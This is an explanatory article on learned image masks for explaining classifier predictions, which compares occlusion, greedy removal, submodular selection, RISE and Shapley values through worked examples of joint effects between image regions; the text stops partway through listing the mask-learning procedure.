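# Differentiable learned image masks for explaining classifiers, and how they capture the joint effect of included and excluded regions

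## Explaining a prediction by hiding parts of the image

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "truck". A learned mask explains one such assignment. It gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the pixel stays visible and how much is replaced by something uninformative, such as a blur. An optimisation procedure adjusts these values step by step until it finds a small region that serves as the explanation, either because hiding it is enough to make the classifier stop predicting the class or because showing only that region is enough to keep the prediction.

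Fong and Vedaldi (2017), two researchers at the University of Oxford, introduced the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They claimed that one of its advantages over older techniques was that it takes several regions of the image into account together. To judge that claim, we need to be clear about what the classifier outputs and what it means to hide part of an image.

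### The class score

A classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score, and picks the class with the highest score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a typical classifier on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a public image collection, so it returns 1,000 scores for each picture.

There are two versions of it. The last layer of the network produces raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$, which may be negative and have no fixed scale. These are the scores before the softmax. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

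$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores for dog, cat and truck are 5, 3 and 1. The softmax gives dog a probability of about 0.87. If an edit to the image raises only the cat's raw score, from 3 to 5, the dog's probability falls to about 0.50 even though its raw score is still 5.

This is why Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when generating an image to maximise one class. An image can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, and found the resulting images less striking.

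There is also a decent case for using the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount $t$ to every raw score changes no probability, because the factor $e^t$ cancels from the fraction. If $t$ varies with the picture, say with the brightness of one corner pixel, networks with and without $t$ still give identical probabilities for every picture, but their raw scores respond differently to that pixel. An explanation based on raw scores can therefore differ between two classifiers that behave the same way. The drop in a raw score when someone covers a region has the same weakness, since $t$ may change along with the region. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, except for methods that work poorly when it saturates. The derivative of a class's probability with respect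 to its own raw score is $y_c(1-y_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of one half but only about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice between explaining the probability and the raw score as debated. It contains a theorem about Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse heatmap from one of the network's internal layers. According to the theorem, the heatmap for the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's raw-score heatmap and that of each rival class. The subtraction tends to cancel out evidence for a second object in the picture, which is only sometimes desirable.

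Fong and Vedaldi learned masks that lowered the softmax probability, while the follow-up by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, used the score before the softmax. A given drop in the class score therefore means different things in the two papers.

### The gradient and the saliency map

The oldest way to estimate which pixels matter with little computation is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, giving the rate at which the score changes as that value changes slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used to train a network, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass.

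Simonyan and colleagues turned the list into a picture by taking the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel and plotting it as brightness. They called this a saliency map, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines the term through the gradient. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, avoid the term because some authors apply it to any heatmap that explains a prediction. Here it means only the gradient map.

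Saliency maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and reached an error of 46.4% with a network trained without any bounding boxes. The winner, which did use location labels in training, reached 29.9%. But the maps are noisy, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes their match with the regions a person would pick out as rough at best.

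A bigger difficulty than noise is that a gradient describes a tiny change to the picture, while hiding an object is a large one. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that the gradient for a picture of a car shows what would make it more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives an example in which yellow flowers cover part of a rooster. Changing the flower pixels to uncover the bird would probably raise the rooster score, so the gradient map marks the flowers even though they aren't evidence for a rooster.

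Fong and Vedaldi made the same point with the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$$

Its gradient is $w$, whatever the picture. The saliency map of a robin and the saliency map of an empty sky are then identical, and neither can be an explanation of its own picture. (Simonyan and colleagues had used this very classifier to motivate saliency maps, on the ground that a large weight marks an important pixel. That is true of the classifier in general, but it says nothing about the picture at hand.)

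Suppose the score for a two-pixel image is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and let hiding a pixel mean setting it to 0. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the gradient (2, 3), but hiding the same pixel affects their scores differently. In the first image, hiding the first pixel lowers the score by 2, and hiding the second changes nothing because it is already black. In the second image, hiding the first pixel changes nothing, and hiding the second lowers the score by 3.

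Multiplying the gradient by the picture, pixel by pixel, fixes this case. It gives (2, 0) and (0, 3), which is exactly how much the score drops when each pixel is hidden. Fong and Vedaldi derive this product by differentiating the score with respect to the mask instead of the picture, evaluated where the mask leaves everything visible. Montavon and colleagues show that for networks built from rectified linear units with no constant terms, the products add up to the score.

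However, the individual entries can be wrong even when their total is correct. If a score equals the larger of two pixel values, 1 and 0.9, the products of gradient and pixel value are 1 and 0, but hiding the brighter pixel lowers the score by only 0.1, because the score then equals the other pixel's value. Saturation can instead make the entries too small. When a classifier is nearly certain, the gradient of its probability can be close to zero across the image, even though covering the whole object would ruin the prediction. To learn how hiding a region affects a non-linear classifier, one has to hide it and run the classifier again.

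### The mask and the perturbed image

Write $x_0(u)$ for the original picture at pixel $u$, $r(u)$ for the replacement image (what appears where the original is hidden) and $m(u)$ for the mask. The perturbed image is a mixture of the two pictures:

$$\hat{x}(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr)\,r(u)$$

Where the mask is 1 the original pixel stays, and where it is 0 the replacement takes its place. Consider one pixel with brightness 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a replacement of 120:

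- at $m = 1$ the perturbed pixel is 200;
- at $m = 0.25$ it is $0.25 \times 200 + 0.75 \times 120 = 140$;
- at $m = 0$ it is 120.

In a colour picture, the same mask value applies to all three channels. The effect of a mask always depends on what replaces the hidden content. If the replacement had been 195, hiding the pixel completely would have changed it by only 5 brightness levels, which would barely have hidden it.

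Fong and Vedaldi use this mixture when the replacement is a constant colour or random noise. For blur, the mask instead sets the blur strength at each pixel. In their printed formula, the blur is strongest at $m = 1$, which contradicts the rest of the paper, where 1 means visible. Fong and colleagues make the strength proportional to $1 - m(u)$, which restores the convention.

Fong and colleagues start from a mask that is either 0 or 1 at each pixel, and allow values in between only so that a gradient method can adjust the mask gradually. They then push the values back towards 0 and 1, because a pixel that is 40% visible is hard to interpret.

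### The class score as a function of what is visible

A mask of only 0s and 1s either keeps or replaces each part of the picture. If we divide the picture into $n$ regions, we can define $v(S)$, for any set $S$ of regions, as the class score when the regions in $S$ are kept and the rest are replaced. With the classifier, picture and replacement image fixed, $v$ depends only on which regions are visible. It equals the original score when every region is visible, and the score of the replacement image alone when none is.

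*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods fit this description. Each combines a way of removing features, a choice of output to examine, and a way of condensing the many values of $v$ into a readable explanation.

A tiny case, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use for a related purpose, makes the function concrete. The picture has two regions with one value each, both equal to 1, and the class score is their product. The whole of $v$ is then a list of four numbers, here worked out for two different replacements:

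| Visible regions | Score with replacement (0, 0) | Score with replacement (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| region 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| region 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Region 1 looks irrelevant in the right-hand column because its replacement happens to equal the original. The classifier and the image are the same in both columns.

With the full list, one could look up the effect of hiding any group of regions, but the list quickly becomes too long to compute as the number of regions grows. Each region is either visible or hidden, so $n$ regions give $2^n$ combinations. Ten regions give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. A grid of 7 by 7 squares, which is still coarse for a photograph, gives about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, and a classifier processing a thousand pictures a second would need nearly 18,000 years to run them all. The masks that Fong and Vedaldi learned for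 GoogLeNet, the network in most of their experiments, have 28 by 28 cells. If each cell could only be 0 or 1, there would be roughly $10^{236}$ combinations.

Exact Shapley values divide credit for a prediction among features by considering every combination of them, which Sarpong and Commey consider practical only up to about twenty features. Beyond that, methods that explain a prediction by hiding parts of the input can test only a small number of combinations. Fong and colleagues treat the need to find representative perturbations as the first difficulty of this approach. These methods differ largely in how they choose which combinations to test.

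### The claim about joint inclusion and exclusion

Fong and Vedaldi cite two earlier methods that edit an image and observe the classifier's output. One greedily greys out segments until the classifier misclassifies the image. The other occludes fixed regions and plots the drop in the class score. Fong and Vedaldi say both are limited by their "approximate nature", and that their own differentiable method makes it possible to consider "the effect of the joint inclusion/exclusion of different image regions".

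Occlusion covers one region at a time, so it uses only the values of $v$ with a single region missing, whereas a learned mask can hide any group of cells at once. Greedy greying also tests combinations, since by its third step it has three segments hidden together. Covert and colleagues classify both the greedy method and the learned mask as ways of selecting a subset of features, and put occlusion in a different category, with methods that remove features individually. Any difference between a learned mask and greedy removal must therefore lie in how they search through the combinations.

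Fong and Vedaldi write only that the method allows joint effects to be considered, not that it finds them. They do not define a joint effect as a quantity, and none of their experiments measures one directly. A 28-by-28 mask can represent any combination of its cells, but gradient descent tries only a few hundred masks, and each step relies on the same kind of local slope that made the saliency map misleading. This leaves open whether gradient descent finds the combinations that matter, and whether it does so where occlusion and greedy removal fail.

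## What a joint effect is, and why testing regions singly or greedily can miss it

We can only judge whether a search finds joint effects once a joint effect is a number. As before, let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, and let $N$ be the set of all regions. Hiding a group of regions $H$ lowers the score by

$$D(H) = v(N) - v(N \setminus H)$$

The joint effect of two regions A and B is the drop from hiding both, minus the two drops from hiding each on its own:

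$$J(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\})$$

When $J$ is zero, the drop from hiding both regions equals the sum of the separate drops, and testing regions singly misses nothing. $J$ is positive when hiding both lowers the score by more than that sum, usually because either region can substitute for the other. It is negative when hiding both lowers the score by less, usually because the classifier needs both regions and loses most of its score when either is hidden. For a larger group, $J$ is the drop for the whole group minus the sum of the single drops.

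### Two robins on a branch

Suppose a photograph shows two robins, A and B, on a branch, C, and that the probability of the class "robin" follows this rule:

$$f = 0.9(a + b - ab) + 0.1c$$

Each letter is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The bracket equals 1 as long as at least one bird is visible. (No real classifier computes this, but it is small enough to check by hand.)

| Hidden regions | Probability of "robin" | Drop |
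|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| all three | 0 | 1.0 |

The joint effect of the two birds is $0.9 - 0 - 0 = 0.9$, and the joint effect of either bird with the branch is zero. Ranking the regions by their separate drops puts the branch first and the birds last, even though removing both birds lowers the score by 0.9.

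Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, use a more general quantity with the opposite sign. For any set $S$ of regions already visible, they define the interaction of regions $i$ and $j$ as

$$\Gamma(i,j \mid S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

If $S$ contains every region except $i$ and $j$, then $\Gamma = -J$. Allowing other choices of $S$ is useful because the interaction of two regions can depend on which other regions are visible. For example, a robin's head and body may have no joint effect while a second robin is visible, but a large joint effect once the second robin is removed.

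The joint effect also depends on which class score we measure. Suppose there are only two classes, each visible robin adds 5 to the raw score for "robin", and the rival class has a raw score of 0. With two, one and no robins visible, the raw score for "robin" is 10, 5 and 0. Hiding either bird lowers it by 5 and hiding both lowers it by 10, so the joint effect is zero. The softmax turns the same raw scores into probabilities of 0.99995, 0.993 and 0.5. Hiding one bird now lowers the probability by less than 0.01 and hiding both lowers it by about 0.5, so the joint effect is about 0.49. Some of the apparent redundancy between regions can therefore come from the softmax levelling off near 1.

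### Hiding one region at a time

The method that Fong and Vedaldi described as occluding fixed regions comes from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. The recorded probabilities form a heatmap of how much the prediction depends on each place.

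One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable class. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel affected the prediction more than covering the text. So occlusion can find evidence that inspecting the network's internal features would miss.

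In the picture of the robins, covering one bird at a time with a small square would show no effect for either bird. A larger square could help, since it measures the combined effect of everything it covers. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and recommends 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. However, the size of the square also limits which joint effects the map can show. If the birds sit at opposite ends of the branch, a square large enough to hide both also hides the branch, so the drop in the classifier's score can't be attributed to the birds alone.

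Testing every pair of positions would solve this case, but the number of tests grows quickly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used small moving patches to find which part of a picture each unit of a network responds to, and needed about 5,000 occluded copies per picture. With 5,000 positions, there are about 12.5 million pairs and 21 billion triples.

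Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, kept the moving window but replaced the grey square. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates what the classifier would output if the contents of the window were unknown. It works as follows:

1. Take a window of 10 by 10 pixels and the slightly larger patch around it, 14 by 14.
2. Draw ten plausible fillings for the window from a statistical model of image patches (a multivariate normal distribution), given the pixels around it.
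3. Run the classifier on each filling and average the ten probabilities of the class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability, and credit the difference to every pixel in the window.
5. Move the window and repeat. The windows overlap, so each pixel's final value is an average over all the windows that contained it.

The comparison in step 4 uses the logarithm of the odds. If $p$ is the original probability and $p_w$ the average with window $w$ unknown, the window receives

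$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p_w}{1-p_w}$$

Positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it. In the two-class example above, the log-odds are proportional to the raw score, so this measure would show no joint effect between the birds. It would remove redundancy that comes from the softmax, but not redundancy inside the network.

Sampling a window's content from its surroundings introduces another kind of redundancy, because the window then scores highly only if its content matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from the neighbouring pixels. Sarpong and Commey use the term "conditional value function" for a score that averages over the likely values of the missing features given the visible ones, and contrast it with substituting fixed values. The two generally give different results when features depend on one another, as neighbouring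 pixels do.

Zintgraf and colleagues chose windows over single pixels because they expected a network to withstand the loss of one pixel, though to their surprise losing one had a measurable effect. Their maps for large windows are not simple averages of the maps for small ones, which is what joint effects between neighbouring pixels would produce. If the effects simply added up, a larger window would only smooth the map. But a 10-by-10 window captures only the joint effects inside it. The method is also slow, averaging 20 minutes per picture for the network AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a graphics processor.

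### Greedy removal, and which region it finds

The greedy method that Fong and Vedaldi cite comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used it on a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments. At each step they removed the segment whose absence lowered the correct class's score least, stopping when the network misclassified the picture. The last version before the mistake contains roughly the minimum needed to classify the picture correctly.

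They then ran the same procedure on pictures in which people had outlined the objects. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the simplified bookstores, and paintings in 81% of the simplified art galleries.

This procedure removes the least important segments first and keeps whatever remains as the explanation, so it approximates the smallest region sufficient for the prediction. The short description in Fong and Vedaldi makes it sound like a search for the region whose removal destroys the prediction. The removed segments, which may cover most of the picture, are a poor guide to the smallest such region.

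Zhou and colleagues' procedure does well on the robins. Hiding either bird alone doesn't lower the score, so it hides one of them, say A. With A hidden, hiding B would lower the score by 0.9 and hiding the branch would lower it by 0.1, so the procedure hides the branch next. Robin B remains with a score of 0.9, and no smaller region would be enough.

To look for the smallest destroying region, one would instead hide the region with the largest drop first. Say that the prediction is lost once the score is 0.2 or less. The search then runs like this:

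| Step | Drop from hiding A | Drop from hiding B | Drop from hiding C | Choice | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | C | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | – | A (a tie) | 0.9 |
| 3 | – | 0.9 | – | B | 0 |

Greedy removal hides all three regions, although hiding A and B is enough to bring the score to 0.1. It hides the branch first because the branch is the only region with any effect on its own, and it never puts the branch back. The error can be much larger. If the branch were replaced with ten twigs that each contribute 0.01, greedy removal would hide all ten before either bird, and would end up hiding twelve regions when hiding two would be enough.

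Greedy search can also fail when the aim is to keep the prediction. Take another picture with three regions and these scores:

| Visible regions | Class score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.00 |
| B and C | 0.95 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.90 |
| A | 0.85 |
| B, or C | 0.40 |

Suppose a set of regions is sufficient if it keeps the score at 0.8 or higher. Starting from the full picture, hiding A lowers the score by 0.05, while hiding B or C lowers it by 0.10, so a greedy search removes A first. B and C remain with a score of 0.95, and removing either would lower it to 0.40. The search therefore stops with two regions, even though A alone would have been enough. Hiding A had little effect because B and C together can replace it, though neither can alone.

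### Going back for the regions that greedy removal discarded

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built a more careful method on the same backward step, which finds what they call sufficient input subsets. The user sets a threshold for the score. The algorithm hides features one at a time by replacing each with its average value in the data, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the score highest, until all are hidden. Then it restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features form one sufficient subset. The algorithm hides that subset for good and repeats the search on the remaining features, until they can no longer bring the score up to the threshold.

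The search hides every feature before restoring any because the score can fall below the threshold and rise above it again as more features are hidden. A search that stopped at the first fall would miss a smaller subset of remaining features that also scores above the threshold.

If we run this algorithm by hand on the previous example, it first returns the subset containing B and C. It then hides both and tests A alone, which scores 0.85, so A becomes the second subset. The algorithm still finds the best answer, but only after the larger one. On the robins, with the same threshold of 0.8, it returns one bird and then the other. This list shows that either bird is enough on its own, which neither occlusion nor a single greedy search showed.

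Carter and colleagues prove that removing any one feature from a returned subset drops the score below the threshold, and that the search that found the subset passed through no smaller sufficient one. The subset may still not be the smallest sufficient one in the whole picture, as B and C show. Hiding all the returned subsets together brings the score below the threshold (unless they make up the whole input, a case the proof leaves out). But it may hide far more than necessary, because hiding one feature can be enough to disable a subset that works only as a whole.

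Greedy backward elimination is also slow. Removing all $p$ features one at a time takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs of the classifier. For the 28-by-28 grid of Fong and Vedaldi's masks, that is about 308,000 runs, whereas they learned a mask in 300 gradient steps. For the individual pixels of a 224-by-224 picture, it is about 1.26 billion runs, which would take about two weeks at a thousand runs per second.

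### When adding regions greedily comes with a guarantee

Greedy search can also start from an empty picture and add regions. In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose this approach because a mathematical guarantee applies to it under certain conditions. They cut a picture into a grid, use an existing heatmap to sort the squares into groups of similar importance, and treat each group as a region. The algorithm repeatedly adds the region that raises a score $F$ the most, until it has $k$ regions.

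The guarantee requires that adding a region never lowers $F$, and that $F$ has diminishing returns. For any set $S$ inside a larger set $T$, and any region $i$ outside both,

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \ge F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)$$

A region adds at least as much to a small selection as to a larger one that contains it. Functions with this property are called submodular. If $F$ is also never negative, a theorem that Nemhauser and colleagues published in 1978 guarantees that the greedy selection $S$ satisfies

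$$F(S) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) F(S^*)$$

where $S^*$ is the best selection of the same size. Greedy search thus reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

The number follows from how much of the gap to the best value each greedy step closes. At any step, adding all $k$ regions of the best selection would close the whole gap. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each one alone to the current selection sum to at least that gap, so at least one of these regions closes $1/k$ of it or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is never more than $1/e$.

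Evidence that works only in combination breaks this argument. Suppose a picture shows a single robin, with head A and body B, and the classifier recognises it only when both are visible:

$$g = 0.9ab + 0.1c$$

The best pair is A and B, with a score of 0.9. From an empty picture, however, adding the head alone gains nothing, and neither does adding the body. No single region of the best pair closes half of the gap, as the proof requires. Greedy search adds the branch first, then one part of the bird, and stops at 0.1, which is 11% of the best value. (This is the earlier deletion failure in reverse. Hiding a set of regions lowers $f$ by exactly the amount that showing the same set contributes to $g$.)

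The probability $f$ does have diminishing returns, because a second robin adds nothing once one is visible. So the guarantee covers a greedy search on $f$ for regions to keep, but not one for regions to hide. The same holds for any score in which regions provide redundant evidence, which makes greedy selection easier for keeping regions than for hiding them.

Chen and colleagues define $F$ as the sum of four terms, not as the class score alone. The terms measure how certain the classifier is, how much the selected regions differ from one another, how well the selected regions alone match the target's features, and how badly the rest of the image matches those features. The researchers added the last term to capture joint effects, since some regions matter little in isolation but are indispensable as part of a group.

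Testing from both sides helps. Gu and colleagues write the idea as

$$F(S) = v(S) + v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

which adds what the selected regions achieve alone to what the picture loses without them. For the two robins, $F$ is 0.9 for each bird and 0.2 for the branch, so greedy search now selects both birds before the branch. The values for $g$ are the same, and there the search selects the head and the body. In the example where greedy removal kept B and C, it now starts with A, assuming that an empty picture scores zero.

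The guarantee does not carry over, though. Chen and colleagues prove that their $F$ has diminishing returns, assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation. Gu and colleagues prove that the two-sided score can have diminishing returns only if every region's gain is constant, whatever else is in the selection. This is because the two-sided formula gives a region the same gain whether it is added first or last. Under diminishing returns, the region's gain at any other point must lie between those two values, so it must also be the same. The theorem does not cover the other two terms that Chen and colleagues used, but it undermines the general argument.

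The two-sided search can fail in practice too. Suppose there are two robins again, and the classifier recognises each only by its head and body together. Hiding any one of the four parts doesn't lower the classifier's score, because the other bird is intact, and showing any one part alone doesn't raise it, because one part isn't enough. All four parts therefore have an $F$ of zero, while the branch has 0.2, so greedy search picks the branch first.

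A successor by the same group, *Less is More* (2025), needs fewer runs because it builds the ranking from both ends. Papers on this approach have been slow to stop claiming the guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still states that its scores are submodular and cites the constant-factor bound. The first version of *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, did the same, at least in its framing, and reported keeping over 95% of greedy search's performance with about a fifth of the computation. In 2026 Gu and colleagues replaced that framing with the theorem above. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions between regions may break exact submodularity but maintains that greedy search remains effective.

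Gu and colleagues also give some direct evidence from running greedy search on one image with two models that locate objects from text descriptions. If a score has diminishing returns, the gains from greedy search cannot grow from one step to the next. The gains mostly shrank for Grounding DINO, with local exceptions, but they grew for Florence-2, which suggests that some regions work in combination. One image is weak evidence of how common this is, and neither model is an ordinary image classifier. But a single increase in the gains is enough to rule out diminishing returns for that model and image.

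Greedy search performs well in these papers. On bird photographs, Chen and colleagues improved on the earlier HSIC-Attribution by 6.1% on the insertion score, the average class score as regions appear in ranked order. But greedy search picks whichever region raises the score most at the next step, so it has an advantage on a measure that rewards early rises. A high insertion score doesn't mean the first few regions are the best combination of that size. Gu and colleagues found that their faster search, given a large budget, could slightly outperform full greedy search, which they attribute to escaping poor early choices.

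### Averages over combinations

Some methods avoid a step-by-step search by testing many combinations and averaging the results. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of the picture many times and then, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, weights the random masks to produce the heatmap. Each mask's weight is the class score of the masked picture, so a pixel is bright if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Gu and colleagues used 5,000 random masks per picture for RISE in their object detection experiments.

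Averaging over random masks handles the two robins because some masks hide one bird when the other is already hidden, a combination that is never tested in occlusion. If each region is visible half of the time, the average of $f$ is 0.95 when robin A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The difference is 0.45 for each bird and 0.1 for the branch.

Shapley values average more systematically. For $d$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

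$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The weights correspond to adding the regions in every possible order and averaging what region $i$ contributes when it is added. In the robin example, the Shapley values are 0.45 for each bird and 0.1 for the branch. They add up to the full score, and the birds rank above the branch.

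What an average cannot do is identify a combination. Compare $f$ and $g$ with a plain sum, $h = 0.45a + 0.45b + 0.1c$:

| | $f$: either bird is enough | $g$: both parts are needed | $h$: the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from hiding A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Drop from hiding A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Joint effect of A and B | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Score with A alone | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |

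The Shapley values are identical in all three cases, and so are the differences between average scores that RISE would estimate. But A alone produces the pair's full effect in $f$, half of it in $h$, and none of it in $g$. The averages are therefore not enough to determine which region to keep or which to hide.

Averaging can also spread the credit too thinly. If the picture has ten robins and any one of them is enough, each robin gets a Shapley value of 0.09 while the branch still gets 0.1, so the branch ranks first again.

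A learned mask, by contrast, is meant to be a single combination of regions whose effect anyone can check by running the classifier once. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) draws the same distinction between dividing the value of combinations among their members and finding a small combination with a guaranteed value, which is very hard.

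### How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient region

Wäldchen and colleagues study functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, which can be written as logical circuits, a special case of neural networks. They call a set of inputs relevant at level $\delta$ if holding those inputs fixed and setting the others at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least $\delta$. The fixed inputs correspond to the visible region of an image, and the random values correspond to the replacement for the hidden region.

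They illustrate circuits with the function "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$", which also works here. When all three inputs are 1, the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees that output, while fixing only $x_1$ preserves it with probability 0.75. One input is therefore enough at level 0.75, but level 1 requires two.

For any level of at least one half and below 1, deciding whether a relevant set of at most $k$ inputs exists is complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$. Roughly, the problem is hard because there are exponentially many sets to search, and because checking even one set means counting outcomes over all the random values of the other inputs.

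Sampling makes the check much easier in practice, provided one doesn't care about sets whose probability lies just below the required level. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version of the problem that ignores these borderline cases. Even for that version, with $d$ inputs and any $\alpha > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most $d^{1-\alpha}$ times the size of the smallest, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The entire input is at most $d$ times the size of the smallest set, so a fast algorithm cannot guarantee a much better answer than returning everything. For Shapley values, however, efficient approximations exist in some cases.

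These results concern the worst case, and photographs may be far easier than the circuits in the proof. They also assume random replacements. With a fixed replacement image, such as a blur, checking a region takes one run of the classifier, so the counting difficulty disappears. Finding the smallest sufficient region can still require a long search. For example, a picture might be divided into 49 squares such that any eleven are sufficient, but only one particular set of ten is. To find that set, a method that learns about the classifier only by running it on chosen sets may have to try nearly all of the 8.2 billion sets of ten.

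The worst-case result also applies to gradient descent. Unlike greedy removal, gradient descent can adjust all the cells of a mask at once and restore a region it hid earlier, but neither ability guarantees that it finds the smallest region.

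## How gradient descent learns a mask

Gradient descent lowers a loss through many small changes, so it cannot optimize a mask in which each region is either visible or hidden. Fong and Vedaldi therefore let every mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each region then has a slope, which is the rate at which the class score falls as the region fades into the replacement image. These slopes determine which regions gradient descent fades further and which it restores.

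### One slope for every mask value

The chain rule gives all the slopes at once. When the perturbed image $\hat{x}$ is a mixture of the original picture $x_0$ and the replacement $r$, the slope at pixel $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m(u)} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{x}_k(u)}\,\bigl(x_{0,k}(u) - r_k(u)\bigr)$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. Backpropagation through the classifier supplies the first factor for every pixel in one pass, and the second is just the difference between the original and the replacement. Suppose a grey pixel has brightness 200 and its replacement 120, and the class score currently rises by 0.0001 per brightness level. The slope for its mask value is then 0.0001 × 80 = 0.008. When one mask cell covers many pixels, its slope is a weighted sum of theirs.

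One run of the classifier and one backward pass give the slopes for all 784 cells of a 28 by 28 mask. Occluding the cells one at a time would take 784 runs.

With a fully visible mask and a black replacement, the formula reduces to the product of gradient and picture, which can badly misjudge the effect of hiding a region. Gradient descent improves on this estimate by running the classifier on the new, partly hidden picture after each step and using backpropagation to compute new slopes. In a photograph of two robins, the slope for one bird can change a great deal once the other has begun to fade.

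The method needs the classifier's gradients, even though Fong and Vedaldi call the classifier a black box. It works with any architecture that allows backpropagation, without inspecting individual layers. A mask learned this way can't explain a classifier available only through a web service that returns scores, but occlusion, greedy removal and RISE can.

### The 2017 objective and its settings

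The basic deletion objective has two terms:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + f_c(\hat{x})$$

The sum is the hidden area, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of hidden area, and $f_c$ is the class score, which in most of the paper's experiments is the softmax probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to each mask value is the slope of the class score minus $\lambda$. Descent therefore fades a region if its slope is greater than $\lambda$ and restores it if the slope is smaller.

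For GoogLeNet, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Use blur as the replacement, with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels.
2. Try circular masks in the centre of the picture. Start from the smallest circle that suppresses the class score by 99%, where 100% would mean lowering it to the score of the fully blurred picture.
3. Store the mask as a grid of 28 by 28 values. Enlarge it eightfold to the size of the picture, and smooth the result with a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels.
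4. Apply the enlarged mask, run the classifier and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate from the loss to the 784 mask values.
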